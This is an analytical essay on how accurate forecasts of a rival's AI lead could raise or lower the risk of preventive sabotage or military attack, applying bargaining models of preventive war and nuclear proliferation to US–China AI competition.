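# Accurate forecasts of a rival's coming AI lead and the risk of preventive sabotage or attack

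## What would it mean to attack a rival's AI programme before it pulls ahead?

A preventive attack on an AI programme is one state's attack to stop another from gaining a commanding lead in artificial intelligence. The usual example is the United States and China, which both have advanced AI industries and nuclear weapons. A government that expects to fall behind can work harder, bargain, accept the result, or try to damage the rival's programme while there is still time. Its choice depends partly on when its leaders think the rival will pull ahead, how far, and with what consequences. Better forecasts would change those beliefs, but it is not obvious whether they would make an attack more or less likely.

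According to the essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a country that thinks its rival is on the verge of a breakthrough may expect economic, technological and military subjection, and great powers facing threats of that kind have sometimes started wars. In *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, recommended that the US government run an exercise on when and how it might stop China from developing advanced AI. Hu Xijin, a former chief editor in Chinese state media, answered that China would fire missiles at the American mainland if the United States struck Chinese data centres, according to the Taiwanese broadcaster SETN in *華府智庫籲白宮「考慮軍事打擊中國1處」*. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash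 (2025) put the probability of a preventive war over AI low in absolute terms, but even a low probability of war between nuclear powers deserves attention.

### What the rival might gain

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of tasks. Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. AGI could lead quickly to superintelligence, because AI systems that do AI research can help build better AI systems, which then do the research better still. Rapid progress that feeds on itself like this is called an intelligence explosion. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says its early stages are arguably visible already, because AI engineering now relies so much on AI coding agents.

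A country that entered an intelligence explosion a few months before its rival might come out of it very far ahead. At the extreme, it could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all other states and keep doing so. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) doubt that any AI system will provide one. A large obstacle is second-strike capability, a nuclear power's ability to retaliate even after a nuclear attack. An AI lead would be decisive only if it reduced the expected harm from retaliation to a level the leading state could bear, which would require many difficult technical conditions to hold at once. But Patell and Guest argue that if foreign governments see American AI development as a severe enough threat, the risk of extreme action against the United States may rise even if the threat is not technically feasible.

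Fear alone need not end in an attack, since the two sides could strike a deal. But a deal is hard to reach during a power shift, meaning a change over time in how well each side would do in a war or a bargain. A state that will be stronger later cannot commit now to not exploiting that strength, which political scientists call a commitment problem. Advanced AI makes this problem worse than usual. Patell and Guest observe that a sum of money that looks enormous today might look trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer, so a promise guaranteed by that sum would do little to reassure a rival.

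### Prevention, preemption and precaution

A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, when no attack by the rival is imminent. The textbook case is Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor. A state attacks preemptively when it believes the rival is about to attack, and the textbook case is Israel's opening strike on Egypt in 1967. In *The Implications of Preemptive and Preventive War Doctrines*, the strategist Colin Gray (2007) distinguishes the two by whether the enemy has already decided on war. In preemption it has, and the victim can only try to hit first. A preventive war is a war of choice, which Gray calls "shooting on suspicion".

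Governments have blurred "preemption" and "prevention", and Gray suspects they sometimes do so on purpose. In 2002 President George W. Bush claimed a right to act "preemptively" even when the time and place of the enemy's attack remained uncertain, which is a fair description of prevention. The same confusion appears in writing on AI, where a LawAI commentary describes a hypothetical country that already has AGI attacking "preemptively" before its rivals get it. By Gray's definitions that attack is preventive, as is nearly every attack in this debate, because training a model in a data centre is not an imminent attack.

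Gray also describes a third, less often mentioned category, precautionary war. A state wages one to be safe, because a threat might emerge some day, without any strong conviction that one is growing. A preventive attacker, by contrast, thinks it knows what is coming. Better forecasts could therefore remove the case for some precautionary attacks, but they could also turn a vague suspicion into a conviction and so supply the case for a preventive attack.

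### From hidden sabotage to open strikes

Attacks on an AI programme differ in how openly the attacker acts. Covert sabotage hides who caused the damage, and perhaps that anyone did, so the victim may blame a failure on bad luck. In an open cyberattack, the victim can tell that damage done through computer networks was an attack, and the attacker accepts that the victim will probably work out who did it. A physical strike uses bombs, missiles or drones against data centres or the infrastructure that keeps them running.

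More visible attacks tend to carry a greater risk of retaliation. Stokes, quoted in Wilkins's *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (2026), thinks that cyberattacks to sabotage AGI might not provoke a large-scale response, and also notes that conventional munitions would be enough to bomb a data centre. Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data centres in the Middle East on 1 March 2026, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). Iran was responding to an American military operation, not to a forecast about AI, so the case shows that states now attack data centres but offers little evidence about why a state would attack one to stop a rival's research.

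It is unclear whether any of these methods would stop a determined rival. Rendall and colleagues are unsure that cyberattacks would work, and they find it hard to imagine a government going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. A state can also threaten sabotage without carrying it out. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed deterrence regime, states would threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. Such threats often come with a red line, a stated limit that is supposed to trigger the response when crossed.

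The choice of method depends on a forecast of how far ahead the rival will be. Sabotage that delays the rival by three months would erase a three-month lead, but it would barely reduce a three-year lead and would still risk a war.

### The five parts of a forecast

A usable forecast of a rival's AI lead can state when the lead will arrive, how large it will be, how long it will last, what power it will confer, and how sure the forecaster is. "China will get there first" and "America will get there first" include none of these details and are hardly forecasts. A forecaster can be right about some of the details and badly wrong about others.

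Most public attention goes to the date when AGI will arrive. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans on nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimates have moved earlier quickly since then, and many people now expect AGI within a decade. However, Stokes warns that its arrival may be neither discrete nor observable, so there may be no clear event to date. A government considering an attack also cares about the last day on which the attack would still work, rather than the day AGI arrives. That day comes earlier, and forecasting it requires a separate estimate of how fast the rival could recover or hide.

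The size of a lead is harder to state because AI has no good unit of measurement. Analysts can count planes and missiles, but AI "escapes easy counting", in the words of Rendall and colleagues, and tests of AI capabilities are imprecise and often misleading. Two intelligence services could study the same programme and disagree about who is ahead. Patell and Guest also raise the possibility that a small initial lead compounds into a much larger one, in which case even a correct measurement of today's gap could be a poor guide to next year's.

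The length of a rival's lead may matter more than its size. A state that expects to catch up in two years only has to get through those two years. Patell and Guest use this to argue that American promises of restraint would only have to hold until the strategic situation changed. Some analysts go further and argue that espionage would make any AI advantage short-lived. If they are right, a frightened government that correctly forecasts the date and size of the lead but assumes it is permanent will greatly overestimate the danger.

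A forecast of a rival's lead also has to cover what the lead would be good for. Stokes argues that AGI would not produce geopolitical dominance by itself. A state would have to apply it to valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, which could sometimes prove unworkable. The most alarming military possibilities are that AI could find an opponent's missile submarines and mobile launchers, or run an impenetrable missile defence. Rendall and colleagues report both worries, but also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat such efforts and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. This part of the forecast depends on judgements about war and economics as much as about computing, so a more accurate count of a rival's chips improves it only a little.

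The last part is the forecaster's confidence. Patell and Guest list three things a rival of the United States might be unsure of: whether a decisive strategic advantage is possible at all, whether the United States is on track to get one, and whether it would want to use it to threaten the rival's survival. All three must hold for the danger to be real, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose a government gives the first a 50% chance, the second 50% if the first holds, and the third 50% if both hold. It then puts the danger at one in eight. Better technical forecasts could bring the second probability close to certainty, but the danger would still be only about one in four. Forecasts of US computing power cannot settle the third question because it concerns intentions.

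### Precise and wrong

Accuracy is how close a forecast comes to what happens. Forecast precision is how narrowly it pins down the date, size and likelihood of a rival's lead. People easily take one for the other. Suppose that one analyst expects a rival to reach superintelligence some time between 2028 and 2040, that another names the spring of 2029, and that the rival gets there in 2034. The first forecast was accurate and of little use for planning. The second was precise and five years out. (With probabilities, accuracy shows only over many forecasts: of the events to which a good forecaster gives a 70% chance, about 70% should happen.)

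An analyst who forecasts a rival's lead to a single season is a more dangerous adviser than one who gives a range of twelve years, because a cabinet can plan around a season, while a wide range gives it reasons to wait. If the date is too early, the state may attack a programme that was years from success or was never going to succeed. If it is too late, the state may relax, then panic when it discovers the lead, with time left only for force. A successful attack also prevents anyone from finding out whether the rival would have taken the lead by the forecast date.

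Gray concedes that the more distant a danger is, the more guesswork is involved in judging how severe it will be and when it will come. But he rejects the demand for perfect intelligence, because it would rule out all preventive action, and asks only that intelligence be good enough to guide a decision. Leaders who agree with him will act on uncertain forecasts, and a forecast with a narrow range is likely to seem more reliable than it is.

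### A deadline or an all-clear

Better forecasts of a rival's AI lead could make a preventive attack either more or less likely. The argument that they make it more likely is that a known date sets a deadline. Leaders who can see when the rival will pull ahead can also see when their chance to stop it ends, so they have less excuse to delay the decision. Rendall and colleagues lend this argument some support. They expect that policymakers without concrete evidence will tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which lowers the risk of preventive war, and that an attack would be especially likely if a rival's intelligence explosion were evident. Patell and Guest likewise find that reassurance is hardest when one country is certain to gain powerful new capabilities alone, and easier when its adversaries have realistic doubts.

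The other intuition is that a known date removes false alarms. A government that sees its rival is ten years from a breakthrough, or heading for a modest and temporary lead, has no reason to attack this year. Rendall and colleagues supply evidence for this side as well, noting that when the balance of power is hard to read, both sides may go to war believing they have a good chance of winning. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) takes up the same disagreement, asking whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous period before AGI or from the race itself.

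A more precise forecast can make an attack more or less likely, depending on how likely leaders already think a rival's dominance is. Suppose they put the harm from that dominance at 100 and the harm from an attack at 30, and they expect an attack to succeed. They will attack whenever they think the chance of dominance is above 30%, so a vague forecast of 20% leads to no attack. Suppose a more precise forecast would give either 5% or 50%. To be consistent with the vague forecast, it must average 20%, which means giving 50% one time in three. The chance of an attack therefore rises from zero to one in three. If the vague forecast is 35% instead, the leaders attack on that forecast alone. With the more precise forecast, they attack only two times in three, because that is how often it would now give 50%.

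The calculations assume that the rival's behaviour is fixed and that the sharper forecast is right on average, and either assumption could be wrong. They also leave out bargaining. Two governments that both foresee the 50% have a strong reason to look for a settlement less harmful than an attack, and the theory of preventive war is largely about why they might fail to find one.

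## Why can a certain forecast of decline lead to war?

War destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, so there should be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100, each has a half chance of winning a war, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever won. Each can expect 40 from a war, so both would prefer any division that gives each more than 40. If one state grows stronger, it can demand a larger share, but the other is still better off accepting a smaller share than fighting. According to IGCC (2025), a University of California institute that studies conflict, relative power affects who gains more from a settlement but not how likely a war is.

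On this reasoning, a declining state should expect worse and worse deals, but no war. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two main reasons why rational leaders might still fail to reach a deal. The first is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and each has reasons to bluff. The second is the commitment problem, in which one side would later have a reason to break the deal.

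Better forecasts can help prevent war when the risk comes from private information. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once. Russia therefore saw little need to compromise. Japan could not correct the mistake, because the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts and a detailed explanation would have revealed the war plan. With an accurate estimate of Japanese strength, Russia might have conceded more over Korea and Manchuria.

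A commitment problem can lead to war even when forecasts are accurate, each side knows the other's strength, costs and aims, and both agree on how the balance of power will change. Fearon argues that this agreement is partly why preventive wars happen. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies both of Fearon's explanations for war to a race for superintelligence and puts more weight on the commitment problem.

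### A deal that fails in the second period

Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 now and another worth 1 later. The declining state would win a war with probability p now and q later. It loses c in any war, and the winner takes all the remaining prizes. If the declining state attacks now, it has a probability p of winning both prizes, so its expected gain is 2p − c.

If the declining state keeps the peace, the most the rising state can give it now is the whole first prize, worth 1. Later, the rising state only has to offer what the declining state could then get by fighting, which is q − c. The best peaceful deal is therefore worth 1 + q − c to the declining state.

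Suppose p = 0.8 and c = 0.1, so that war now is worth 1.5 to the declining state. If its chance of winning will stay at 0.8, peace is worth up to 1.7, and it has no reason to attack. If its chance will fall to 0.1, peace is worth at most 1.0, so it attacks.

Both states could do better with a deal than with a war. Suppose a war would also cost the rising state 0.1, so that it expects 0.3 from fighting now. If it gave up the whole first prize and 0.6 of the second, it would keep 0.4, and the declining state would get 1.6 instead of the 1.5 it expects from fighting. But once the rising state has a 90% chance of winning, it can refuse to hand over the 0.6, because the declining state would gain nothing by fighting for it. The declining state foresees this, so it rejects the deal even if its rival sincerely intends to keep its promise.

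Raising the cost of war does not at first make the declining state more likely to prefer peace, because it lowers the value of fighting now and the value of threatening to fight later by the same amount. Higher costs favour peace only once the later threat has become worthless. With p at 0.8 and q at 0.1, a war would have to cost the declining state more than 0.6 before it preferred the best peace on offer. A nuclear war could easily cost more than that, which is a reason to doubt that the example applies unchanged to the United States and China.

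A longer future makes the problem worse. If the new balance of power will govern ten later prizes instead of one, a fall from 0.80 to 0.77 is enough to make war the better choice, because war is then worth 8.7 and the best peace 8.6.

In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) had people play a similar two-stage game in a laboratory. In each stage, the rising player made an offer and the declining player either accepted it or fought. The odds shifted in the rising player's favour between stages. Smaller shifts in power led to fewer preventive wars, as the arithmetic implies.

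### Fear of the later peace

The declining state in the example attacks because it dislikes the peace it would have to accept later, not because it expects its rival to attack. Fearon illustrates this with the American-led war over Kuwait in 1991. Iraq would not have invaded the United States even if it had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, but controlling so much oil would have given it leverage over the United States, which depended on oil imports.

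A forecast of decline can lead to war even if the declining state does not think badly of its rival. A rising state with moderate aims will still ask for better terms when it can get them. Evidence that the rival has no wish to destroy anyone may calm the worst fears about an AI lead, but the declining state will still fear worse terms on trade, territory and security.

Fearon sees the same difficulty in Europe before the First World War. German leaders believed that Russia's military power was growing dangerously, and both they and Austrian leaders feared what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans. Russia might have liked to promise restraint there in return for not being attacked. The promise would not have been credible, because a stronger Russia could push harder in the Balkans and Austria would have had to accept it. Fearon does not think this alone caused the war. German leaders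 seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, so the forecast of Russian growth probably made them more willing to risk a war rather than determined to start one.

### Large and rapid shifts

Fearon's full model has an endless series of prizes. Let p₁ be the rising state's chance of winning today, p₂ its chance from the next period onwards, and δ the weight both states give to the next period relative to this one. The declining state attacks when δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)². The loss c occurs only once while the prizes continue, so for patient states, with δ close to 1, the right-hand side is close to zero and even a modest rise can lead to war.

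Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, instead assumes that war permanently destroys a fraction of the prize. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, the value that the two sides save by not fighting. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize and both states are very patient, a shift of more than 25 percentage points is enough.

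The speed of the shift matters because the rising state can concede only so much at a time. If its power grows slowly, it can keep the peace with a series of concessions, each large enough to make waiting worthwhile for the declining state. If its power jumps, the declining state would need compensation for all its future losses at once, and the rising state can offer only what is currently in dispute. A forecast that a rival will pull far ahead within months is therefore more dangerous than a forecast of the same lead developing over twenty years. However, Krainin (2015) shows that slow but persistent shifts can also cause preventive war, sometimes only after a delay.

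Powell also describes how war can start without any shift in power. A state may be able to deter its rival indefinitely but find that staying armed permanently costs more than a war to remove the threat. In a 1953 letter to his secretary of state, President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or dictatorship. Leaders who reason this way need a forecast of how long the rivalry will last, because a state that can bear the burden for five years may be unable to bear it for fifty.

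When two states have a commitment problem, learning more about each other can make war more likely. Powell's example is Britain in the 1930s. While British leaders were unsure what Hitler wanted, they kept making concessions in the hope of satisfying him. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939, they grew more confident that they faced an opponent they would rather fight than satisfy. They had learned more about Germany's aims than about its future strength, but a forecast of a rival's strength can also remove the hope that concessions will satisfy it.

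### When the decline is only probable

In Fearon's model and Powell's simpler one, leaders know exactly how far their power will fall, whereas real leaders have only a forecast. Suppose that in the two-period example, the declining state's chance of winning will fall from 0.8 to 0.1 with probability π and otherwise stay at 0.8. Peace is then worth 1.0 if the chance falls and 1.7 if it doesn't, for an average of 1.7 − 0.7π. War is still worth 1.5, so the state attacks when π is above about 0.29.

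Now compare leaders who know only π with leaders who have a perfect forecast and learn, before they decide, whether the fall will come.

| Chance of the fall (π) | Best peace pays, on average | Attacks if leaders know only π | Attacks with a perfect forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.63 | Never | 10% of the time |
| 0.2 | 1.56 | Never | 20% of the time |
| 0.3 | 1.49 | Always | 30% of the time |
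| 0.5 | 1.35 | Always | 50% of the time |

As in the first section's simpler example, a better forecast causes wars when leaders start below the threshold and prevents some when they start above it. The declining state gains in both cases. For example, at π = 0.2 its average payoff can rise from 1.56 to 1.66. A government therefore has reason to want better forecasts even when they make war more likely.

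A better but still imperfect forecast can make war more likely than either the original forecast or a perfect one would. Suppose leaders start at π = 0.2, and a new intelligence programme moves their estimate to 0.1 or 0.3 with equal probability. If they attack only when the estimate rises to 0.3, the chance of an attack goes from zero to 50%, compared with 20% under a perfect forecast. In 70% of those attacks, the decline would not have happened.

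The numbers in this example illustrate a mechanism and do not estimate the risk of any real war. Like the simpler example, it assumes that the rival's behaviour is fixed, forecasts are right on average, a war is final and leaders care only about average payoffs. It also assumes that the rising state keeps everything the two sides save by avoiding a later war, and the results depend heavily on this. If the declining state could claim that saving instead, and a war would also reduce its rival's payoff by 0.1, the declining state would attack only when π was above 0.57. At π = 0.5, it would then never attack after a vague forecast but would attack half the time after a perfect one.

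Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, build a bargaining model in which one state has a new weapon and the other has some probability of acquiring it in each period. War occurs only if the weapon would shift power by more than the two sides' combined costs of war and the rival is likely enough to get it soon. Because the decision depends on what leaders expect, they may attack a rival that would never have acquired the weapon, or fail to attack one that is about to.

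Bas and Coe apply the model to the Musket Wars in early nineteenth-century New Zealand. Maori tribes in the north got guns from European traders first and attacked tribes further south. Bas and Coe argue that the northern tribes attacked because traders would soon supply their enemies too. But muskets also made attacking easier, so the northern tribes might have gone to war even if they had expected to keep their advantage.

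In their model, war can also start before either side has the weapon, if one side is much more likely to get it first and leaders have a good idea of what it will do. Most new technologies change the balance of power only a little, so leaders who don't know what a new one will do tend to expect a modest effect and see no reason to fight. A convincing forecast that AGI will transform military power could give them a reason, even if nobody knows when AGI will arrive. Still, Burdette and Demelash think a state is more likely to go to war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

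Statistical studies support the claims that expected decline makes war more likely and that uncertainty about the decline makes war less likely. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) found that when a state's expected chance of winning future wars rises, another state becomes more likely to start a war against it. *Peaceful Uncertainty* assumes that states must estimate future shifts in power from past and present capabilities, and concludes that models with perfect foresight predict too many wars. A Vanderbilt dissertation, *Essays on Power Shifts, Information Uncertainty and International Conflict*, found that large expected shifts are less likely to provoke war when they are more uncertain.

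Researchers cannot observe what past leaders expected, so they have to infer it from measures of power. The calming effect of doubt may also depend on which governments are studied. If most governments in the historical record saw only a small chance of a steep decline, the worked example implies that doubt would have kept most of them at peace. Doubt would be much less likely to restrain a government that already thought decline was likely.

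### The value of waiting

Leaders can also put off the decision. Suppose a state knows that its rival will take the lead in year 4, and that an attack will still work until then. Attacking in year 1 would bring the losses of war sooner for no benefit. The state can instead spend three years bargaining, and its rival may have setbacks in the meantime.

Now suppose the state thinks the rival's lead is equally likely to arrive in any of years 1 to 5. If it waits through the first year, it runs a 20% risk of losing its chance to attack. If the lead has not arrived by then, the risk in the second year is 25%, because only four years remain. It rises to 33% in the third year, 50% in the fourth and 100% in the fifth.

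Leaders who refuse to accept a 20% risk will attack at once on the vague forecast, even though they would wait if they knew the lead was due in year 4. More patient leaders, who might accept a yearly risk of up to 30%, would wait two years and attack at the start of the third. There is a 40% chance that the rival will have pulled ahead by then, so they would attack 60% of the time. If they knew the exact date and still thought preventing the lead was worth a war, they would attack just before that date every time unless something changed first.

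Bas and Coe reach a similar result for a rival whose chance of success grows over time. The state that already has the weapon delays the losses of war by waiting to attack until the rival seems close, and sometimes the rival gets lucky and succeeds early. If the state could follow the rival's progress perfectly, its reason to attack would be strongest just before the rival succeeded. Without any view of that progress, it would have to spread its estimate of when the rival would succeed over many periods, and the danger might never seem urgent enough to justify an attack.

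Bas and Coe suggest that this helps explain why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union before its first nuclear test in 1949. American intelligence had expected a test by 1953, with a low probability for 1951 or 1952, so American leaders could think they had time. Bas and Coe acknowledge that their model cannot show whether this mattered more than the material and moral costs of a war.

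The value of waiting depends on how the two sides can use the time. Talks alone do not solve a commitment problem, because the rising state's promise is no more binding after three years of talks. The two sides have to change the future balance of power or make the promise enforceable. In nineteenth-century Europe, states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains, which Fearon interprets as a way to reduce the incentive for preventive war. Chadefaux notes in *Bargaining over power* (2011) that states also create demilitarised zones or abandon arms programmes to avoid an attack. Bas and Coe doubt that transfers would work for a very powerful technology, because the rising state would have to give up enough to endanger its own survival. The promises of restraint that Patell and Guest propose for the United States also face the problem of enforcement.

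A rising state can also use negotiations to gain time. The Vanderbilt dissertation models a rising state that deliberately stalls until the power shift is complete, while pretending the delay is unavoidable. In the model, this avoids war only because the declining state cannot tell that the delay is deliberate. A declining state with an exact forecast would be harder to deceive, since it would know when its chance to attack was about to end.

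The explanation so far assumes that neither side can stop the rival's rise without war. Monteiro argues in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* that large, rapid shifts from economic growth alone are rare, and that most result from military investments that a state chooses to make and that the threat of attack might deter.

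## When does a clearer view of a rival's programme prevent an attack?

The threshold examples so far treated the power shift as fixed, meaning that it comes whatever the rival's leaders decide and the declining state can stop it only by force. A power shift is chosen if it comes only when the rival builds something, such as a nuclear weapon. In that case, the rival may decide not to build if it expects the declining state to notice the programme and attack. Good intelligence still helps the declining state decide when to attack, but it can also prevent an attack by deterring the rival from building.

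### Building in secret

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, model a rival that decides whether to make a military investment that would leave it much stronger in the next period. Its opponent, the observer, gets a signal about that decision, but the signal can miss an investment. The observer then attacks or offers a settlement, which the rival can accept, or reject by fighting. If the rival invested and there is no war, the balance of power shifts in the rival's favour.

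When the observer is certain to see any investment, there is no war. If the resulting shift in power would harm the observer less than a war would, the observer accepts it. If the shift would do more harm than a war, the observer would attack, so the rival, knowing this, does not invest. The rival still cannot commit to behaving well once it is strong, but it can stay weak, and the observer can see that it has.

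Peace is less secure when the rival might build in secret. If the observer attacked only when it had proof, the rival would be tempted to build in secret. If the rival always did so, the observer would do better to attack without proof. But if the observer always attacked without proof, the rival would gain nothing by building. Neither side can settle on a predictable policy, so in equilibrium the rival sometimes builds in secret and the observer sometimes attacks without proof.

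In a simplified version without bargaining, suppose the rival gains 50 from finishing a build-up, loses 10 by starting one, and loses 30 if attacked, whether or not it has built anything. The observer loses 60 if the build-up succeeds and 20 if the observer attacks, and an attack always works. The observer's intelligence detects a build-up with probability s and never raises a false alarm.

If the observer attacks only on proof, the rival gains 50(1 − s) − 30s − 10 on average by building, which is positive when s is below 0.5. In that range, the rival builds just often enough that an observer whose intelligence finds nothing puts the chance of a hidden build-up at one-third, and so is indifferent about attacking. The observer attacks without proof just often enough to make the rival indifferent about building.

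| Chance of detecting a build-up | Rival builds | Observer attacks | Observer attacks a rival that built nothing | Rival finishes the build-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33% | 80% | 53% | 7% |
| 25% | 40% | 70% | 40% | 10% |
| 40% | 45% | 55% | 24% | 15% |
| Above 50% | Never | Never | Never | Never |

Better detection makes an attack less likely, whatever the starting level. But until the chance of detection passes 50%, improving it also makes the rival more likely to build, because the observer attacks less often on suspicion. An observer that mainly wants to stop the build-up might therefore be disappointed by a modest improvement in its intelligence.

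Debs and Monteiro, who apply their argument to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, also find that more effective preventive wars are more likely to hit states that are not arming. In the example, reducing the observer's losses from attacking has the same effect. If those losses were 6 instead of 20, and detection stayed at 25%, the rival would build only 13% of the time. But the observer would attack on much less suspicion, and its chance of attacking a rival that had built nothing would rise from 40% to 58%.

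### How close is the programme to success?

A nuclear programme takes years, so an observer can usually watch it before deciding whether to attack. In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, Bas and Coe (2016) divide the programme into two stages. In each period, the rival has some chance of completing its current stage. The observer sometimes learns which stage that is, and everyone knows at once if the rival gets the weapon. Investment costs the rival nothing, and the observer would rather attack a programme in its second stage than let it continue.

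Under these assumptions, and without a deal, the rival invests at every opportunity, no matter how good the monitoring is. The rival gains nothing by holding back, because the observer concedes only what it must to keep the rival from going to war. In Debs and Monteiro's model, by contrast, threats deter building because investment is costly, and a rival that provokes a preventive war has paid for a build-up that brings it nothing.

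The observer attacks if it learns that the programme is in the second stage, and relaxes and waits if it learns that it is still in the first. If it learns nothing, its suspicion grows, and after enough silent periods it may attack without evidence. The rival might get the weapon by surprise before then, or the observer might attack a programme that was still far from success.

Suppose the rival has a 20% chance each year of completing the first stage and, once in the second, a 30% chance each year of completing that. If the observer confirms that the programme is in the first stage and then gets no news for a year, it should put the chance of the second stage at 15%. That chance rises to 25% after two years without news and 41% after five, but it never passes 58%, because a rival that had been in the second stage for long would probably have finished by now, and the observer would know.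 An observer willing to attack at 50% would do so after ten years without news, while one that required 60% would never attack without further evidence.

In this model, better monitoring reassures the observer when the programme is still in the first stage, but exposes the programme once it has reached the second. Which effect is larger depends on the observer's patience. With the same chances of progress, suppose the observer attacks after one year without learning the programme's stage. If its yearly chance of learning the stage rises from 20% to 80%, the formulas in Bas and Coe imply that the probability of war falls from 93% to 83%. The probability of war against a first-stage programme falls from 76% to 44%, while the probability of war against a second-stage programme rises from 17% to 39%.

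An observer that attacks only after detecting a programme starts no mistaken wars, so better monitoring cannot prevent any. The same improvement raises its probability of going to war from 32% to 65%, because it catches more programmes before they succeed. Both calculations hold the observer's patience fixed. Better monitoring usually makes the observer more patient, but in Bas and Coe's simulations this generally does not cancel the effect of catching more programmes. Unless monitoring is poor and the observer is impatient, better monitoring generally leads to fewer mistaken wars and fewer new nuclear powers, but more wars overall.

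A small delay to the rival's programme makes the rival less likely to get the weapon before the observer attacks, but a large delay can make the observer so much more patient that the rival becomes more likely to get it, although war becomes less likely.

Bas and Coe tested part of the theory on 22 episodes from the history of nuclear programmes. They counted a programme as nearing success when the earliest date in an American intelligence estimate was at most four years away. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* concludes that a programme's progress, and estimates of that progress, explain how most confrontations between a proliferator and a potential attacker went. However, the test relies mostly on American estimates, even where another country was the likely attacker. Where there were no estimates, Bas and Coe sometimes had to infer a government's beliefs from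 the programme's actual progress.

A deal could avoid both the weapon and a war. In a later theory of such deals, Bas and Coe find that the two sides are more likely to reach one when a programme is rudimentary, or when the observer thinks it is close to success, than in between. The threat of immediate conflict backs a late deal, but the observer must also offer more. A rival that expects a generous late offer will refuse an early one and keep building. The observer's estimate of how close the programme is to success therefore affects what it must offer as well as when it would attack.

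### When the rival knows how good the intelligence is

Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder*, find that more accurate intelligence makes an attack less likely. Their model has one round. The builder secretly decides whether to make a bomb, and the observer's intelligence reports "bomb" or "no bomb". The report is equally likely to be right whether or not there is a bomb, and both sides know how likely that is. A builder without a bomb can prove its innocence by opening its facilities to inspectors, but some builders would rather suffer an attack than the humiliation of opening up.

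The builder most wants to get a bomb without being attacked, and least wants to build one and then be attacked. The observer most wants a rival that has no bomb, so that it doesn't need to attack, but it would rather attack by mistake than let a rival build a bomb.

Suppose the builder's best outcome, having a bomb and being left alone, is worth 1, and its worst, building a bomb and being attacked, is worth 0. Having no bomb is worth w if the builder is left alone and r if it is attacked. If intelligence is right with probability α and the observer attacks exactly when the report is "bomb", building is worth 1 − α on average, and not building is worth αw + (1 − α)r. The two are equal when α = (1 − r)/(1 − r + w).

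Below this threshold, building is attractive enough that the observer attacks after every report of a bomb and sometimes after a report of no bomb. Above it, the observer never attacks after a report of no bomb and sometimes holds back after a report of a bomb, because the builder builds so rarely that many of those reports are errors. If the builder fears being caught more than it regrets missing the chance of a bomb, so that r is at least 1 − w, the observer behaves as it does above the threshold at every level of accuracy.

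Jelnov and colleagues give an example with w = 0.15 and r = 0.1, in which 90% of builders would never open their facilities. The threshold is then about 86% (the paper prints 81.8%, but its formula gives 85.7%). The example assumes 80% accuracy, and the same formulas give results for 70% and 90%.

| Accuracy of intelligence | Builder makes a bomb | Observer attacks | Observer attacks a builder with no bomb |
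|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 65% | 76% | 18% |
| 80% | 74% | 73% | 8% |
| 90% | 11% | 18% | 8% |

Raising accuracy from 70% to 80% makes an attack only slightly less likely and makes the builder more likely to build. At 90%, accuracy is past the threshold, and both building and attacks are much rarer than at 80%. But nearly half of the remaining attacks are mistakes, compared with about one in nine at 80%.

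An observer may attack a builder that has made no bomb even when its intelligence correctly reports this. With 80% accurate intelligence, the observer still attacks 37.5% of the time after such a report if the builder has refused inspection. The observer knows that its intelligence often misses bombs, and the threat of attacking anyway discourages building. *Confronting an Enemy with Unknown Preferences* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2018) shows that the same sequence can occur when a builder without a bomb may want to provoke an attack to win support at home and abroad.

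In the 2017 model, more accurate intelligence never leaves the builder worse off, because it lowers the risk of attack. A builder could therefore gain by leaking information that improves the observer's intelligence. Greater accuracy also reduces the need for inspections. In the example, the minority of builders who would open their facilities at 80% accuracy refuse at 90%, because they can rely on the observer's intelligence to clear them.

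These benefits depend on the builder knowing how accurate the intelligence is. Ma and Biran (2023) find in *Attacking a nuclear facility* that when only the observer knows this, the builder does not necessarily gain from more accurate intelligence. An intelligence service that becomes much better without its rival noticing will detect more programmes, but the improvement cannot deter the rival from starting them.

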